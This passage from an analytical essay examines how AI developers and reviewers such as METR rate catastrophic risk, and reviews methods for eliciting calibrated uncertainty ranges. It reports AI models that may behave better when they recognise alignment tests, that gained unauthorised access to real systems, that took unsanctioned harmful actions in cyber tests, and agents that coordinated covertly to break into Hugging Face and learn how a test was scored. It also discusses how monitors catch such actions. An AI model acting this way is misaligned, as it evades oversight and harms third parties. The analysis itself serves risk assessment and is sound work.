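But a network needs more judgements than simple multiplication does, and if its author enters a single value for each, it gives a single value for the risk. In the budget example, an 80% chance of adequate funding led to a 4.3% chance that all three protections would fail. If the author thinks the chance of adequate funding could be from 60% to 95%, the chance that all three fail ranges from 8.6% (at 60%) to 1.1% (at 95%). Readers will see that range only if the author calculates and reports it.

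## What AI companies' risk reports show

AI companies usually rate the risk that their models will cause a catastrophe with a word such as "low", or judge whether a model has reached a threshold. They seldom give a range. Anthropic's reports are the most useful to follow because METR has reviewed them repeatedly, commenting each time on both the rating and the evidence for it.

### Agreement on the rating, doubts about the evidence

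The 2025 pilot report mainly covered Claude Opus 4 and rated the risk of sabotage very low, but not completely negligible. An internal Anthropic team and METR both reviewed the report and saw unpublished evidence. Bowman and colleagues write that the reviewers endorsed the rating but doubted some of the arguments and evidence. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) says that Anthropic also claimed the assessment would apply to future models within a certain scope. That claim requires more confidence than rating a model that has already been tested.

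In February 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.6 the same rating, and METR again agreed. But METR thought several of the supporting claims were weak without more analysis and experiments. It was mainly concerned that a model might recognise Anthropic's alignment tests and behave better in them than elsewhere. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed, which suggested that they had missed other misbehaviour too. If the tests were less sensitive than Anthropic believed, good results should have reassured the company less.

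METR was more critical of Anthropic's claim that its models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. In a May 2026 review, METR objected that the survey was small, that its answer options were too coarse and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before automating all of it.

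METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the "very low" rating if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It accepted the rating because of evidence that had emerged since the model's release, including METR's own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated research in any key field.

Anthropic may therefore have chosen the right rating but been more confident in it than its published evidence justified, which would be overprecision without optimism. This is hard to confirm because Anthropic gave no range and may have had good evidence that it didn't publish.

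### The August 2026 rating

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the company's models as of 15 July. The most capable were Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model called Model 2. Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" because its uncertainty had increased. It still wrote that its arguments "likely still support" a rating of "very low", as quoted by the blogger Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

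Anthropic defines this risk as the total expected catastrophic harm remaining after safeguards, which makes it a mean. It divides the risk by type of misalignment: already known, unknown and appearing across many situations, or unknown and appearing only in particular ones. For each type, it multiplies the probability that the misalignment exists by the expected harm if it does and by the share of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent.

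The inputs are verbal estimates rather than numbers, though. For example, Anthropic considers severe, widespread and undiscovered misalignment "very unlikely", and thinks its safeguards are "somewhat likely" to limit the harm if it exists. Most of the argument depends on the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to evade oversight without leaving evidence. Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false.

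Doubt about that one claim could raise both the mean and the spread. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 0.02% if the models lack covert capabilities and 1% if they have them. Someone who sees a 5% chance that they have them should put the overall risk at

0.95 × 0.02% + 0.05 × 1% = 0.07%.

If recent events raise that 5% to 25%, the overall risk rises to about 0.27%, and its standard deviation doubles from 0.21 to 0.42 percentage points. The risk is still 0.02% for models without covert capabilities. Anthropic's position makes sense if "very low" describes the risk when its arguments are sound, and "low" also allows for the chance that they aren't.

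Greater uncertainty doesn't always raise the mean estimate of a risk. Someone who was certain that the risk was 0.05% might come to think that 0.01% and 0.09% were equally likely. Their mean would still be 0.05%, but if they based their rating on the highest value they found plausible, it might move from "very low" to "low". A one-word rating can therefore rise when only the uncertainty has increased.

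There are good reasons to rate risk this way. Beliefs about small risks are usually skewed, so finding more uncertainty than expected will often raise the mean estimate as well. Readers who see only the rating will also tend to be more careful. Mowshowitz leans towards rating the risk "medium", but strongly agrees that uncertainty alone would justify "low" even if one accepted all of Anthropic's main claims.

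However, the rating doesn't show which quantity changed, and the right response depends on that. Anthropic should consider restricting the model or adding safeguards if the expected harm has risen, but it may do better to investigate first if only the spread has grown. If an investigation then narrows the spread and Anthropic returns the rating to "very low", readers might think the company has made the model safer when it has only learned more about it.

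It would be a mistake to read too much into small changes in the words anyway.

### How consistently Anthropic uses the words

Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic has no strict definitions of "very low", "low" and "medium". In April 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from Claude Mythos Preview as very low but higher than for earlier models, which suggests that the scale was too coarse to express what its staff wanted to say. In June, Anthropic wrote of Mythos 5 that its assessment "remains that risk is low", but in a later summary it described "low" as a change from "very low".

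The rating for automated research is just as hard to follow. METR reports that the February rating was "very low", but a blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), describes the rating as staying at "low" in August. Anthropic also changed how it described the misalignment threat, from "sabotage" in February to "misalignment in high-stakes settings" in August, so the two ratings may not cover quite the same thing.

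Another problem is that Anthropic's "very low" rating makes sense only for the part of the risk that its main argument covers. Anthropic separately rated the risk from misalignment that someone creates deliberately as "low". Mowshowitz argues that this alone makes the overall risk at least "low", since a sum of harms can't be smaller than one of its parts.

### The surprises behind the change

Anthropic attributed the new rating to incidents in cybersecurity tests. On 30 July it disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three cases. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts, and Mowshowitz notes that it searched only after similar trouble at OpenAI.

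On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported another incident. It had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access and asked it to retrieve data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

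That is 21% of runs, with a 95% interval of roughly 11% to 35%, whereas Anthropic's first search found three incidents in 141,000 transcripts. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because the tasks differed and the models were running without their usual cyber safeguards. But they show that a failure rate measured in one setting may be a poor guide to the rate in another.

Anthropic's first search had also missed a set of transcripts. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a fourth incident, which the company found in August while gathering material for METR. It dated from January and involved an early version of Opus 4.6. After finding it, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, using Claude to review the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged, and found nothing else as serious.

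When METR reviewed Opus 4.6, it drew some of its confidence from weeks of public use without a major incident. The fourth incident had already happened by then. METR's statement was still accurate, because the incident wasn't a catastrophe and didn't happen in public use. But the incident shows that the value of a clean record as evidence depends on how well people notice incidents.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous flaw, and that a flawed model has an 80% chance of causing an incident within a few weeks. If people would notice any incident, a clean record lowers the chance of a flaw to

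(0.1 × 0.2) ÷ (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 1) = 2.2%.

If they would notice only half of such incidents, a flawed model has a 60% chance of appearing clean, and a clean result lowers the chance of a flaw only to 6.3%. Someone who overestimates how much they would notice will therefore underestimate the risk and be too sure of the result.

Anthropic's argument about safeguards has the same weakness. Anthropic expects that a model trying to cause serious harm would need several attempts, and that monitoring would catch at least one. One of its monitors reviews a quarter of the potentially impactful actions taken through the most common coding tools. If that monitor recognised 80% of the harmful actions it reviewed, it would have a 20% chance of catching each attempt, and an 89% chance of catching at least one of ten independent attempts. But if there were a 30% chance that all ten took place where there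 was no monitoring, the chance of catching at least one would fall to 62%.

Anthropic also discovered a gap in its protections against biological weapons. Over 11 months, its filters for dangerous requests were off during 133 million exchanges with contractors. Constantin (2026) writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company raised its February risk rating from "very low" to "low" as a result. Finding one such gap should make a company think others are more likely, so it is reasonable to widen the range of a risk estimate as well as raise it.

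Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames the incidents on poor operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The company had described both alignment problems before, but it was surprised by what they could lead to and by how long an incident could go unnoticed.

### A threshold that Anthropic may have crossed

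For automated research, Anthropic also uses a threshold as an early warning. One way to cross it is for AI progress to double in speed, with automation plausibly responsible for much of the increase. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithms together improve ninefold in a normal year. Doubling the speed would mean two years' progress in one, or an 81-fold improvement.

In August, Anthropic judged that it had not crossed the threshold but was "less confident" about this than before, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). METR, which had access to a private version of the report and other confidential data, concluded instead that the July models had plausibly crossed the threshold, though it judged catastrophic risk from them to be low, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*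 (2026).

The two organisations may disagree less than this suggests, because a yes or no answer can make similar beliefs look opposed. If Anthropic thought there was a 30% chance that it had crossed the threshold, it could reasonably answer "no", and if METR put the chance at 40%, it could reasonably call a crossing plausible. One-word ratings can also mislead, by making different beliefs look the same.

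Anthropic did give one very wide range, but for the size of a possible advance rather than its likelihood. Mowshowitz quotes its description of the most extreme scenario, in which AI that improves AI produces a thousandfold to ten-billionfold advance within a year. Anthropic wrote that its staff had no consensus on how likely this was.

The table shows that METR's reviews have mostly followed the same pattern. The August entry for misalignment relies on a summary in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which says that METR questioned the method but affirmed that the risk is low.

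| Anthropic's assessment | Anthropic's rating | METR's view of the rating | METR's reservations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage, 2025 pilot | Very low, not negligible | Agreed | Some arguments and evidence |
| Sabotage, Opus 4.6 | Very low, not negligible | Agreed | Several weak claims; tests that a model might recognise |
| Automated research, February 2026 | Very low | Agreed, using later evidence | The report's evidence was inadequate |
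| Misalignment, August 2026 | Low | Agreed | The method |
| Automated research, August 2026 | Low | Agreed | The models may have crossed the threshold |

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI and Google DeepMind rely more on capability thresholds than on overall ratings. Under the 2025 versions of their safety frameworks, staff judge whether a model has reached a defined level of ability in an area such as biology or cybersecurity, and the companies apply stronger safeguards if it has. The judgment does not include a probability or a range.

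In July 2025, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as having "High" capability in biology as a precaution, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm. As with Anthropic's rating, readers couldn't tell from the classification alone whether OpenAI had found a dangerous ability or had been unable to rule one out.

A METR pilot study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, covering February and March 2026, is the closest thing to a common assessment. METR concluded that the companies' AI agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, in which AI runs without its developer's permission, but could not make them very robust. The study left out subtler ways for AI to undermine human control, according to URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026). METR's conclusion is more informative than a single threshold because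 it separates two levels of danger, but it doesn't give a range for either.

### What the Hugging Face break-in implied

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR investigated and found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated through an unsanctioned message board. About 700 joined the attack, and their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored.

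The break-in doesn't refute METR's conclusion from the spring, because AI had advanced since then and the agents did not set up a lasting rogue deployment. But it undermines any assurance based on treating the agents as independent. Suppose each of 1,200 agents has a 1% chance of joining an attack. If they decide independently, an average of 12 will join, with a standard deviation of 3.4, and there is almost no chance that 700 will. If they instead coordinate, with a 1% chance that all of them join and a 99% chance that none do, the average is still 12 but the standard deviation is 119. A developer could therefore estimate the average agent's risk correctly without knowing how many agents could join an attack at once.

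The incident also led Anthropic, which was not involved, to check its own records, and made the company less sure that ordinary training would avoid severe misalignment. When developers use similar methods, a surprise at one is evidence about the others, so their risk estimates may all be wrong in the same direction.

### Leaders' personal estimates

Company leaders sometimes give much higher figures than their companies' reports seem to imply. In September 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the chance that things go "really, really badly" with AI at 25%. This wasn't an estimate of extinction or of the risk from Anthropic's current models, so it can be consistent with a rating of "very low" for one kind of harm from one company's models. Because it is a single number, it doesn't show how unsure Amodei was.

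### Selection and incentives

A published estimate can be too low even if every assessor is unbiased. Suppose a company has two versions of a model, each with a true risk of 1%, and its estimate for each is equally likely to be 0.5% or 1.5%. The estimates are right on average. But if the company releases whichever version has the lower estimate, there is a 75% chance that at least one estimate is 0.5%, so the average published figure is

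0.75 × 0.5% + 0.25 × 1.5% = 0.75%.

Low estimates tend to have narrow ranges for arithmetical reasons, so a company's choice of which model to release could make its published reports look both optimistic and overprecise.

Researchers also choose where to work, and those who think a company's models are too dangerous may refuse to join it, or may leave before they would have helped write a risk report. The remaining authors would be more optimistic on average than researchers in general, even if nobody changed their mind.

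Companies also have commercial reasons to present risk as low. In a list that Mowshowitz reproduces, the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin criticises Anthropic for telling Congress that its cybersecurity incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not as evidence of misaligned goals. Anthropic later backed away from this claim. Amodei agreed that the company could have handled the matter better, but replied that it had often accepted commercial costs for safety, for example by delaying Mythos.

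Some incentives discourage low ratings. Anthropic chose to publish a good deal of embarrassing information, and Mowshowitz, a frequent critic, thought more highly of the company for doing so. A company may also prefer a vague or cautious rating because it is harder to prove wrong. Whether incentives push ratings down or up, what a company publishes may differ from what its staff believe, and only their beliefs could reveal a psychological bias.

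Outside reviews reduce these problems but don't remove them. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state that Anthropic could have vetoed their review, although it removed nothing and they changed none of their conclusions. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. METR had far more access for a later study, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Readers can see that METR was very uncertain about how to interpret much of this evidence, but can't judge whether it was uncertain enough.

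Reviewers who rely on a company's information may share its blind spots. METR (2026) ran a few tests of its own when it assessed how well Mythos 5.1 could do AI research, but it relied mainly on background trends and on what Anthropic provided, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. Agreement between METR and Anthropic is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if they had gathered their information separately.

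### Why a few reports cannot establish a bias

The August revisions are weak evidence that Anthropic had been too optimistic, because "very low" was already at or near the bottom of its scale and almost any change would have been upwards. The ratings for misalignment and biological weapons also changed in the same report, after a burst of checking, so the changes are closer to one observation than two.

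The outcomes so far don't show what the right rating was, because a few years without a catastrophe are almost as likely if the risk is low as if it is very low.

The evidence about overprecision is mixed as well. Anthropic overestimated how reliably it would notice incidents, but it also listed reasons it might be wrong, such as models having stronger covert capabilities than it believed. Because the reports don't give ranges, nobody can measure whether it allowed enough for those possibilities. The reports also come from only one company, so nobody can use them to check whether a comparable group of pessimistic assessors would give ranges that are just as narrow.

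## Procedures that judge the range separately from the estimate

A team can set the range around a risk estimate in ways that don't depend on how much harm it expects. An interviewer can ask for the range differently, an analyst can calculate it from past errors, the team can search for failures it has left out, or someone else can set the range. Each procedure addresses a different cause of narrow ranges, so one that works for one team may do nothing for another. Most trials of these procedures come from software projects, weather and sport, where researchers can soon check the answers.

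### Asking for the range in a different way

Interviewers usually choose a confidence level, such as 90%, and ask the expert for a range to match it. *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts* (Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues, 2010) tested a four-step procedure. The expert gives a realistic lower limit, a realistic upper limit and a best guess, and then rates how likely the range is to contain the true value. An analyst can then convert the range to any confidence level. If an expert gives 10 to 20 with 60% confidence, and the belief follows a bell curve, the 80% range is about 7.4 to 22.6.

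In three studies, 79 experts predicted rates of infectious disease or the sizes of marine invertebrate populations. Their 80% ranges contained the true value 68% of the time. In the two studies that allow a comparison, the four-step procedure did better than the usual one by 0.61 standard deviations, but the 95% interval ran from 0.04 to 1.18, so the real advantage could be tiny. These results support letting experts rate their own confidence. Asking for the limits first might also keep people from clinging to their best guess, but the results don't show that the order matters, because the usual procedure also asked for both limits and a best guess.

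*A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment* (Haran, Moore and Morewedge, 2010) divided the whole scale into intervals and asked people for the probability of each, requiring the probabilities to add up to 100%. An algorithm then built a 90% range by starting with the most probable interval and adding its neighbours. The table shows how often the ranges contained the answer.

| Question | People | Range stated directly | Range built from interval probabilities |
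|---|---|---|---|
| High temperature in Pittsburgh a month later | 103 | 74% | 88% |
| High temperature in Washington a month later | 116 | 29% | 74% |
| Years in which US presidents were first elected | 334 | 54% | 77% |

The method changed the width of the ranges but did not bring their midpoints closer to the truth in any of the experiments. For the presidents, the ranges doubled in width from 18 years to 36. But the width also depended on how the form divided the scale. People who saw a temperature scale with ten intervals gave wider ranges than those who saw one with 20.

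In *Does Constructing A Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?*, Hu and Simmons (2022) suspected that people give some probability to every interval because they think they are expected to, even when they consider an outcome impossible. They had people make a best guess, asked a random group to assign probabilities to intervals, and then asked everyone the same questions about their confidence. In one study, 583 American football fans predicted how many points a team would score, and could bet a 20-cent bonus on being within 5 points. Across ten studies, the interval task usually made people more confident and sometimes made no difference. Haran and colleagues had also found that people gave wider ranges in later ordinary questions, but Hu and Simmons could not replicate this.

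The two sets of results can both be right because Haran and colleagues measured whether the ranges fitted the outcomes, while Hu and Simmons measured how sure people felt about their best guess. A regulator who relies on the written range may therefore gain from the method, but shouldn't expect it to make a developer's staff more cautious.

The method needs care with small risks. Equal intervals from 0 to 100% would put nearly every plausible answer in the first interval, so an analyst would have to use intervals such as 0.01–0.1% and 0.1–1%, with 10–100% as the last. Someone who gives the last interval a 2% chance only because leaving it empty feels wrong adds at least 0.2 percentage points to the mean, which would triple an honest estimate of 0.1%.

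A third approach is to name a value and ask how likely the outcome is to exceed it. Jørgensen's *Realism in Assessment of Effort Estimation Uncertainty* recommends this for software projects, with someone other than the estimator choosing the value. In an experiment, 29 developers and project managers estimated the effort for 30 tasks and learned the actual effort after each. Some gave 90% ranges, which contained the actual effort on 64% of the first ten tasks and 81% of the last ten. The others stated the chance that the effort would fall between half and double their estimate. On the first ten tasks they put that chance at 73%, and the effort fell in that range 67% of the time. On the last ten they put it at 71%, and the effort fell in the range 73% of the time.

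Jørgensen repeated the comparison on 70 real projects at two Norwegian companies. In the 47 where staff gave 90% ranges, the actual effort fell within the range 74% of the time. In the other 23, staff separately judged the chance that the effort would be more than half of the estimate and the chance that it would be less than double. They were 88% confident on average, and right 87% of the time. Since a project can't miss on both sides, these figures imply 76% confidence that the effort would fall between half and double the estimate. It did so in 17 of the 23 projects, or 74%.

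Staff were no better at recognising which projects were uncertain. With either question, the correlation between stated uncertainty and actual error was only about 0.26 in magnitude. Jørgensen tested only wide ranges and high confidence, and warns that the advantage might disappear for narrower ranges.

The question may work partly because someone else picks the limits, so a developer can admit doubt without appearing to have chosen a vague answer. A developer in an earlier study said that giving a very wide range "indicates a total lack of competence", and managers did rate developers with narrow ranges as more skilled, even after learning that the ranges were far too narrow. An AI company could use this kind of question by having its reviewers choose a failure rate, say 1%, and asking the team that built the safeguards how likely the true rate is to be higher.

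People using the tool described in *More-Or-Less Elicitation* make repeated comparisons instead of giving numbers, and the software works out which values are consistent with their choices. In four experiments against eight other methods, it greatly reduced overconfidence and produced more accurate best guesses. Improving both makes it attractive for everyday use but less suited to diagnosing what was wrong with an earlier estimate. If a team switched to it and the team's risk estimate rose, nobody could tell whether the old estimate had been too optimistic or merely too precise.

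### Setting the width from past errors

Even with better questions, people still have to judge how wrong they might be. Jørgensen and Sjøberg, in *An Effort Prediction Interval Approach Based on the Empirical Distribution*, instead calculate the range from the errors in past estimates. The analyst chooses a measure of error that separates bias from spread and finds past projects that were about as uncertain as the new one. The analyst then lists the errors on those projects and takes the values that enclose the middle 90%. If actual effort on that middle 90% ran from two thirds to 2.5 times the estimate, a new estimate of 100 hours gets a range of 67 to 250 hours.

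The range in this example is lopsided because the old estimates tended to be too low. A team that has good reason to think it has corrected this bias can shift the errors to average zero without changing their spread. The team then has to state separately whether it expects to be less optimistic and whether it expects to be less uncertain.

On records of 145 software tasks, 90% ranges calculated in this way contained the answer 85% of the time, and 60% ranges did so 58% of the time. Jørgensen and Sjøberg also compared the method with the judgement of 13 software professionals. The professionals' own 90% ranges contained the answer 68% of the time, against 82% for ranges calculated from each person's past errors, but the calculated ranges were more than twice as wide. When Jørgensen and Sjøberg narrowed the calculated ranges to match the professionals' 68%, they were still somewhat wider,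 which suggests that the professionals knew something about individual tasks that the calculation left out. The comparison covered only five tasks, and the calculation used between five and nine past errors.

Reminding people of their record isn't enough if they still set the range themselves. In *Eliminating Over-Confidence in Software Development Effort Estimates*, Jørgensen and Moløkken asked 19 teams at a Norwegian company to estimate the effort for the same project and give a minimum and maximum that they were "almost sure" would contain the actual effort. Nine of the teams first had to recall how far off the estimates for similar projects had been.

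| | Average minimum, as a share of the estimate | Average maximum | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten teams without the reminder | 71% | 150% | 79 points |
| Nine teams with the reminder | 88% | 146% | 58 points |

The nine teams recalled that about one similar project in seven had taken more than twice the estimated effort, and that hardly any had taken much less than the estimate. This reminder made their ranges narrower, because they raised their minimum but mostly ignored the overruns when setting their maximum. Only three of the nine gave a maximum close to the one their own figures implied.

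Jørgensen and Moløkken suggest that the teams wanted to look skilled, or believed they were better than the earlier teams. They recommend detailed instructions for using past errors to set the limits of the range, and a trained facilitator who demands reasons for any departure from the record. Buehler and colleagues similarly found that recalling past delays helped students only when they also had to connect those delays to the task ahead.

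A developer can use this method for AI by recording its errors in forecasting test scores, security flaws and incidents, but its errors on last year's models may be a poor guide to its errors on next year's. Jørgensen and Sjøberg also advise giving less weight to errors with a common cause. If one unexpected jump in ability made ten forecasts wrong, for example, the developer has learned about only one surprise.

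### Weighting experts by test questions

When several experts assess the same risk, an analyst can check which of them give realistic ranges. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the Classical Model for this purpose. Experts give a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for each of several test questions from their own field, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. Hanea and Nane explain in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model* that each expert gets a calibration score and an information score, which together set the expert's weight in the combined forecast.

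A low calibration score means that the results would be surprising if the expert's percentiles were right. On ten questions, a well-calibrated expert should have about one answer fall outside the 90% ranges. An expert with no answers outside the ranges and five on each side of the median would score 0.55. An expert with two answers below the ranges, two above, and three on each side of the median within them would score 0.10. A third expert, also with four answers outside but all of them above the ranges, four in the upper half of the ranges and two in the lower half, would score 0.006.

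The second and third experts both gave ranges that were too narrow, and the third's estimates were also too low. The score penalises both errors but doesn't distinguish them, so to tell whether an expert is optimistic, an analyst has to check whether the true values that missed the ranges were above or below them.

The information score rewards narrow ranges, so that people can't earn a high weight by giving ranges too wide to be wrong. Even if the second expert's information score is twice the first's, the second expert's weight is lower (0.10 × 2 = 0.20, against 0.55 × 1 = 0.55).

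Colson and Cooke reviewed 33 applications of the method between 2006 and March 2015. Fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate, but the weighted combinations were more accurate and more informative than simple averages. Analysts can rarely check the forecasts that the experts were hired to make, and usually judge the weights on the same kind of test questions used to set them, which weakens this evidence. The method is also demanding to run.

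Estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe can't be checked against known answers, so the test questions would have to be about something else, such as how often a new model will evade a monitor. The scores would be more useful for ruling people out than for choosing whom to trust. Someone whose ranges fail on the test questions has given little reason to trust their range for a catastrophe.

An easier option is to combine several people's ranges without testing anyone. Park and Budescu reanalysed two earlier studies and found that several simple ways of doing this reduced the overconfidence typical of individuals. One of them, called enveloping, uses the lowest minimum and the highest maximum as the ends of the combined range. It helps only if people disagree, so it would do little for a team whose members all learned about a system from the same tests.

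### Searching for failures that the range leaves out

Past errors and test questions can't reveal a failure path that nobody has considered. The usual way to search for one is a premortem, an exercise devised by the psychologist Gary Klein and described in *The premortem*. The leader presents the plan and announces that it has failed spectacularly. Each person then writes down every reason they can think of for the failure, including those they would normally withhold out of politeness or caution. They take turns reading out one reason at a time, and the leader uses the list to improve the plan.

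In a 2010 experiment by Veinott, Klein and Wiggins, 178 students assessed a university's plan for an outbreak of H1N1 flu using one of several methods. A premortem lowered their confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing its weaknesses or listing both its strengths and weaknesses. When the students then thought of solutions, confidence recovered most in the premortem group. A team could therefore hold a premortem, propose fixes for a few problems and end up nearly as confident as before.

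*Premortem* (Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, 2020) again found that confidence fell, this time among 53 students judging a plan for a computer security breach. A second experiment, with 43 students, found no clear difference between working alone and working in groups.

Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were overconfident before, and these experiments didn't compare confidence with how the plans turned out. A better test is whether a premortem finds dangers that matter. Gallop and Bischoff drew teams from 101 experienced programme managers and engineers and gave them 45 minutes to find the risks in adding a new fuse to a torpedo. The scenario came from a real project that had run into serious, unforeseen trouble. *The premortem* reports that, compared with teams that brainstormed, teams that used the technique found more risks that a panel judged both creative and plausible,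 and were better at finding the dangers the real project had missed.

Premortems also led people to blame their imagined failures more on things outside their control, such as bad luck, in *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021). Its three studies and a pilot had 2,345 participants in total, who predicted basketball or American football results, set health goals or solved anagrams. Premortems reduced their confidence but made them no more likely to do anything to improve their results. An AI developer doing a premortem might similarly list many reckless users and hostile governments, and overlook its own monitoring.

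Most of these studies measured confidence in a plan, prediction or goal, while the torpedo trial measured the quality of the risks that teams found. No study had participants estimate a range. A premortem can widen a range only if someone then gives each new failure path a probability and a level of harm, and adds it to the calculation. As with fault trees, the length of the list could itself contribute to a higher estimate.

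### Giving the range to someone else

People who have argued for an estimate have a reason to defend it, so the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's procedure for assessing earthquake hazards separates the people who argue for a model from those who set the distribution. The procedure grew out of a disagreement between two large studies in the 1980s of nuclear sites in the central and eastern United States. Their mean hazards were very different, even though their medians were fairly close. Much of the difference came from how the studies had treated uncertainty. The Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee published new guidance in 1997.

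The guidance gives participants distinct roles. Proponents argue for a particular model of where earthquakes happen or how the ground shakes. Evaluators question them and judge the evidence without representing any side, and integrators build a distribution from those judgements. A separate panel reviews the technical work and checks whether everyone kept to their roles. In the most thorough versions, participants meet in a series of workshops, first to review the data, then to challenge the competing models, and finally to examine what their judgements imply.

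Later versions of the guidance ask for the "center, body, and range" of technically defensible interpretations. The centre is the best estimate, the body is the shape of the distribution around it, and the range covers the less likely interpretations that a competent expert could still defend. An evaluator who rejects a model therefore has to explain why it is indefensible, which is harder than explaining why another model is better.

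An AI developer could apply this without a large committee. The team that built the safeguards would act as a proponent, and an outside critic would argue for a higher risk. A third group would produce a distribution that reflects both views, rather than settling on a number between them as a judge might. If the safeguards team estimates the risk at 0.01%, the critic estimates it at 5%, and the third group thinks the critic has a one in ten chance of being right, it should report both possibilities and a mean of about 0.5%.

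The procedure is expensive, and severe earthquakes are too rare for anyone to show that it produces accurate ranges. It also depends on what counts as defensible, so if every expert trained on the same theory, the range will omit anything that theory omits.

### Keeping likelihood apart from confidence

Two organisations that advise governments use separate scales for how likely something is and how well supported that judgement is. American intelligence agencies follow Intelligence Community Directive 203, which assigns a range of percentages to each phrase for likelihood. "Likely", for example, means 55% to 80%. Analysts may also state low, moderate or high confidence in a judgement, based on factors such as the quality of their sources. The directive forbids them from putting a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence, because readers might confuse the two.

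The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for the world's governments, also uses two scales. Its authors rate confidence from very low to very high, based on the evidence and how far experts agree. For findings with enough support, they may add a likelihood, where "very likely" means a probability of at least 90%. Unlike the intelligence agencies, they often give both in one sentence.

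In a 2018 paper on analytic confidence, Jeffrey Friedman and Richard Zeckhauser tested whether people can keep the two ideas apart. They argued that the word "confidence" covers three things: how reliable the evidence is, how widely reasonable opinions differ, and how much new information could change the judgement. In one experiment, each of the three affected national security professionals' evaluations of high-stakes decisions differently. In another, people with little experience of forecasting could consistently tell the three apart when making political forecasts.

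That is encouraging, and suggests a single confidence level is too coarse. Ruth and Omar both put the chance of failure at 1%, but 30 test runs could change Omar's estimate but not Ruth's. If Omar reported only "low confidence", a regulator wouldn't know whether to order those tests or accept that the doubt would remain.

Readers can misinterpret verbal probabilities even when the words are defined on a single scale. In experiments with IPCC statements, the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues found that readers took the phrases to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended, and that printing the numbers beside the words helped. David Mandel and Daniel Irwin, who study intelligence analysis, found that senders and receivers agree better about a probability when it is given as a number.

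Both sets of phrases are also far too coarse for estimates of AI catastrophe. The lowest category on the intelligence scale covers 1% to 5%, and the IPCC's "exceptionally unlikely" covers anything up to 1%, so an estimate of 0.5% and one of one in ten million would both be called "exceptionally unlikely".

Developers who write safety cases face a similar choice, because both the claim and the confidence in it can involve a probability. Barrett and colleagues compare this to a weather forecaster who predicts sun with 95% confidence because their past forecasts were wrong one time in 20. A developer could claim with modest confidence that a system poses no cyber risk, or claim with more confidence that the chance of a given loss is below some percentage. A reader who sees only the claims will think the first describes a safer system, though both could describe the same one. Barrett and colleagues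 knew of no standard guidelines for how AI developers should assess confidence.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, partly follows this approach. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to estimate the probability and severity of the most serious risks. They may express the result as a score, a matrix or a probability distribution, in numbers or in words. When they decide whether a risk is acceptable, they must include a safety margin for uncertainty in the sources of risk, the assessment and the safeguards. The code mentions the historical accuracy of similar assessments as one consideration, which is the same idea as setting a range from past errors.

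But the code doesn't require a range or set the size of the margin. A company could comply by rating a risk "low" and adding a margin it considers appropriate, without stating how uncertain it was. Readers would then have the same difficulty as with Anthropic's August 2026 rating, which used one word for both the expected harm and the uncertainty about it.

### A worked correction

Suppose a team's median estimate of the chance that its model will contribute to a catastrophe is 0.1%, with a 90% range of 0.03% to 0.3%. If the team's belief is lognormal (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale), its mean is 0.13%.

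A reviewer then checks the team's earlier 90% ranges for quantities such as the rate at which models evaded monitoring, and finds that only half of the ranges contained the true value. On a bell curve, the middle 50% of values lie within 0.67 standard deviations of the centre, and the middle 90% lie within 1.64. The reviewer therefore widens the range on the logarithmic scale by a factor of 1.64/0.67, or about 2.4. The new range runs from 0.006% to 1.7%, and the mean rises to 0.43%.

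The team next holds a premortem, which turns up a failure path that nobody had listed. The reviewer gives it a 2% chance of being real, and thinks that if it is, the chance of a catastrophe is 20%. The overall mean becomes

0.98 × 0.43% + 0.02 × 20% = 0.82%.

| | Median | 90% range | Mean |
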